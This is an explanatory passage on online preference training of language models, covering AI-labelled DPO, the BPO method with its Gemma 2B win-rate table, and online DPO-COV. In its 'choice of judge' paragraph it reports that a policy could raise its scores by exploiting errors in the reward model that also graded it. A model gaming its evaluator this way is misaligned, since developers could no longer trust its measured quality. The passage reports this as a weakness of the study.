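Collecting labels during training can supply information that the original pairs lack. With online AI feedback, the current policy writes two responses, a language model chooses the better one, and a DPO step updates the policy on the new pair. This directly addresses drift and the problem of reusing a dataset with another starting model, and it can cover new prompts if the developer adds them. Every pair requires generating text and calling the labelling model. The developer can also change the labelling instructions during training. Chen and colleagues cite Guo et al. (2024), who asked the labelling model to prefer concise responses.

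People cannot easily label new responses after every update, so *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how few rounds of collection are enough. Its method uses the DPO loss but replaces the fixed reference policy with the model that generated the current batch of pairs. With two rounds, the starting model generates the first half of the pairs and the partly trained model generates the second, and each serves as the reference policy for its own half.

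Gemma 2B was trained on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with the same total number of labelled pairs for every preference method. The table shows win rates against the datasets' reference responses, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Reddit TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| Offline DPO | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| DPO with new pairs at every step, fixed reference | 77.2% | 90.6% |
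| BPO with two rounds of collection | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| BPO with new pairs at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

One additional round raised the TL;DR win rate by 8.2 points without increasing the number of labels. However, BPO changed both the source of the pairs and the reference policy, so comparing offline DPO with DPO that uses new pairs at every step better isolates the effect of the new pairs. On TL;DR, the new pairs added 5.2 points, and moving the reference policy added another 12.3.

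Part of the second gain may come from a weaker overall penalty. If each round reached its optimum under the same reward r, the first would give a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and the second would give one proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β). Two rounds with β = 0.1 would then have the same optimum as one round with β = 0.05. Xu, Li and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout, so they did not test whether a smaller β would let ordinary online DPO match BPO. They did show that a better fixed reference was not enough, because online DPO still did worse than BPO when its reference was a model that had already finished BPO training.

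The choice of judge is a larger weakness. The same open reward model labelled the training pairs and was used to calculate the win rates, so a policy could score well by exploiting the reward model's errors. A penalty for distance from the original model would discourage this, but moving the reference policy removes that penalty. Training was also unstable with a single set of adapter weights, a small group of added parameters. The policy deteriorated quickly unless the researchers trained five sets and merged them.

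Fresh labels also make it possible to explore uncertain responses instead of avoiding them. With a static dataset, pessimism steers the policy away from responses that the data hardly cover, including good ones. The online version of DPO-COV reverses the sign of the pessimism term, so the policy tries more responses that π_ref seldom writes, and the labeller can judge them. Chen and colleagues prove that the online version's error also shrinks with more labels, provided that the total label noise again grows slowly. If the labeller consistently prefers long answers, the new labels will have the same bias, and correcting it requires a different labeller, different instructions or an explicit adjustment for length.
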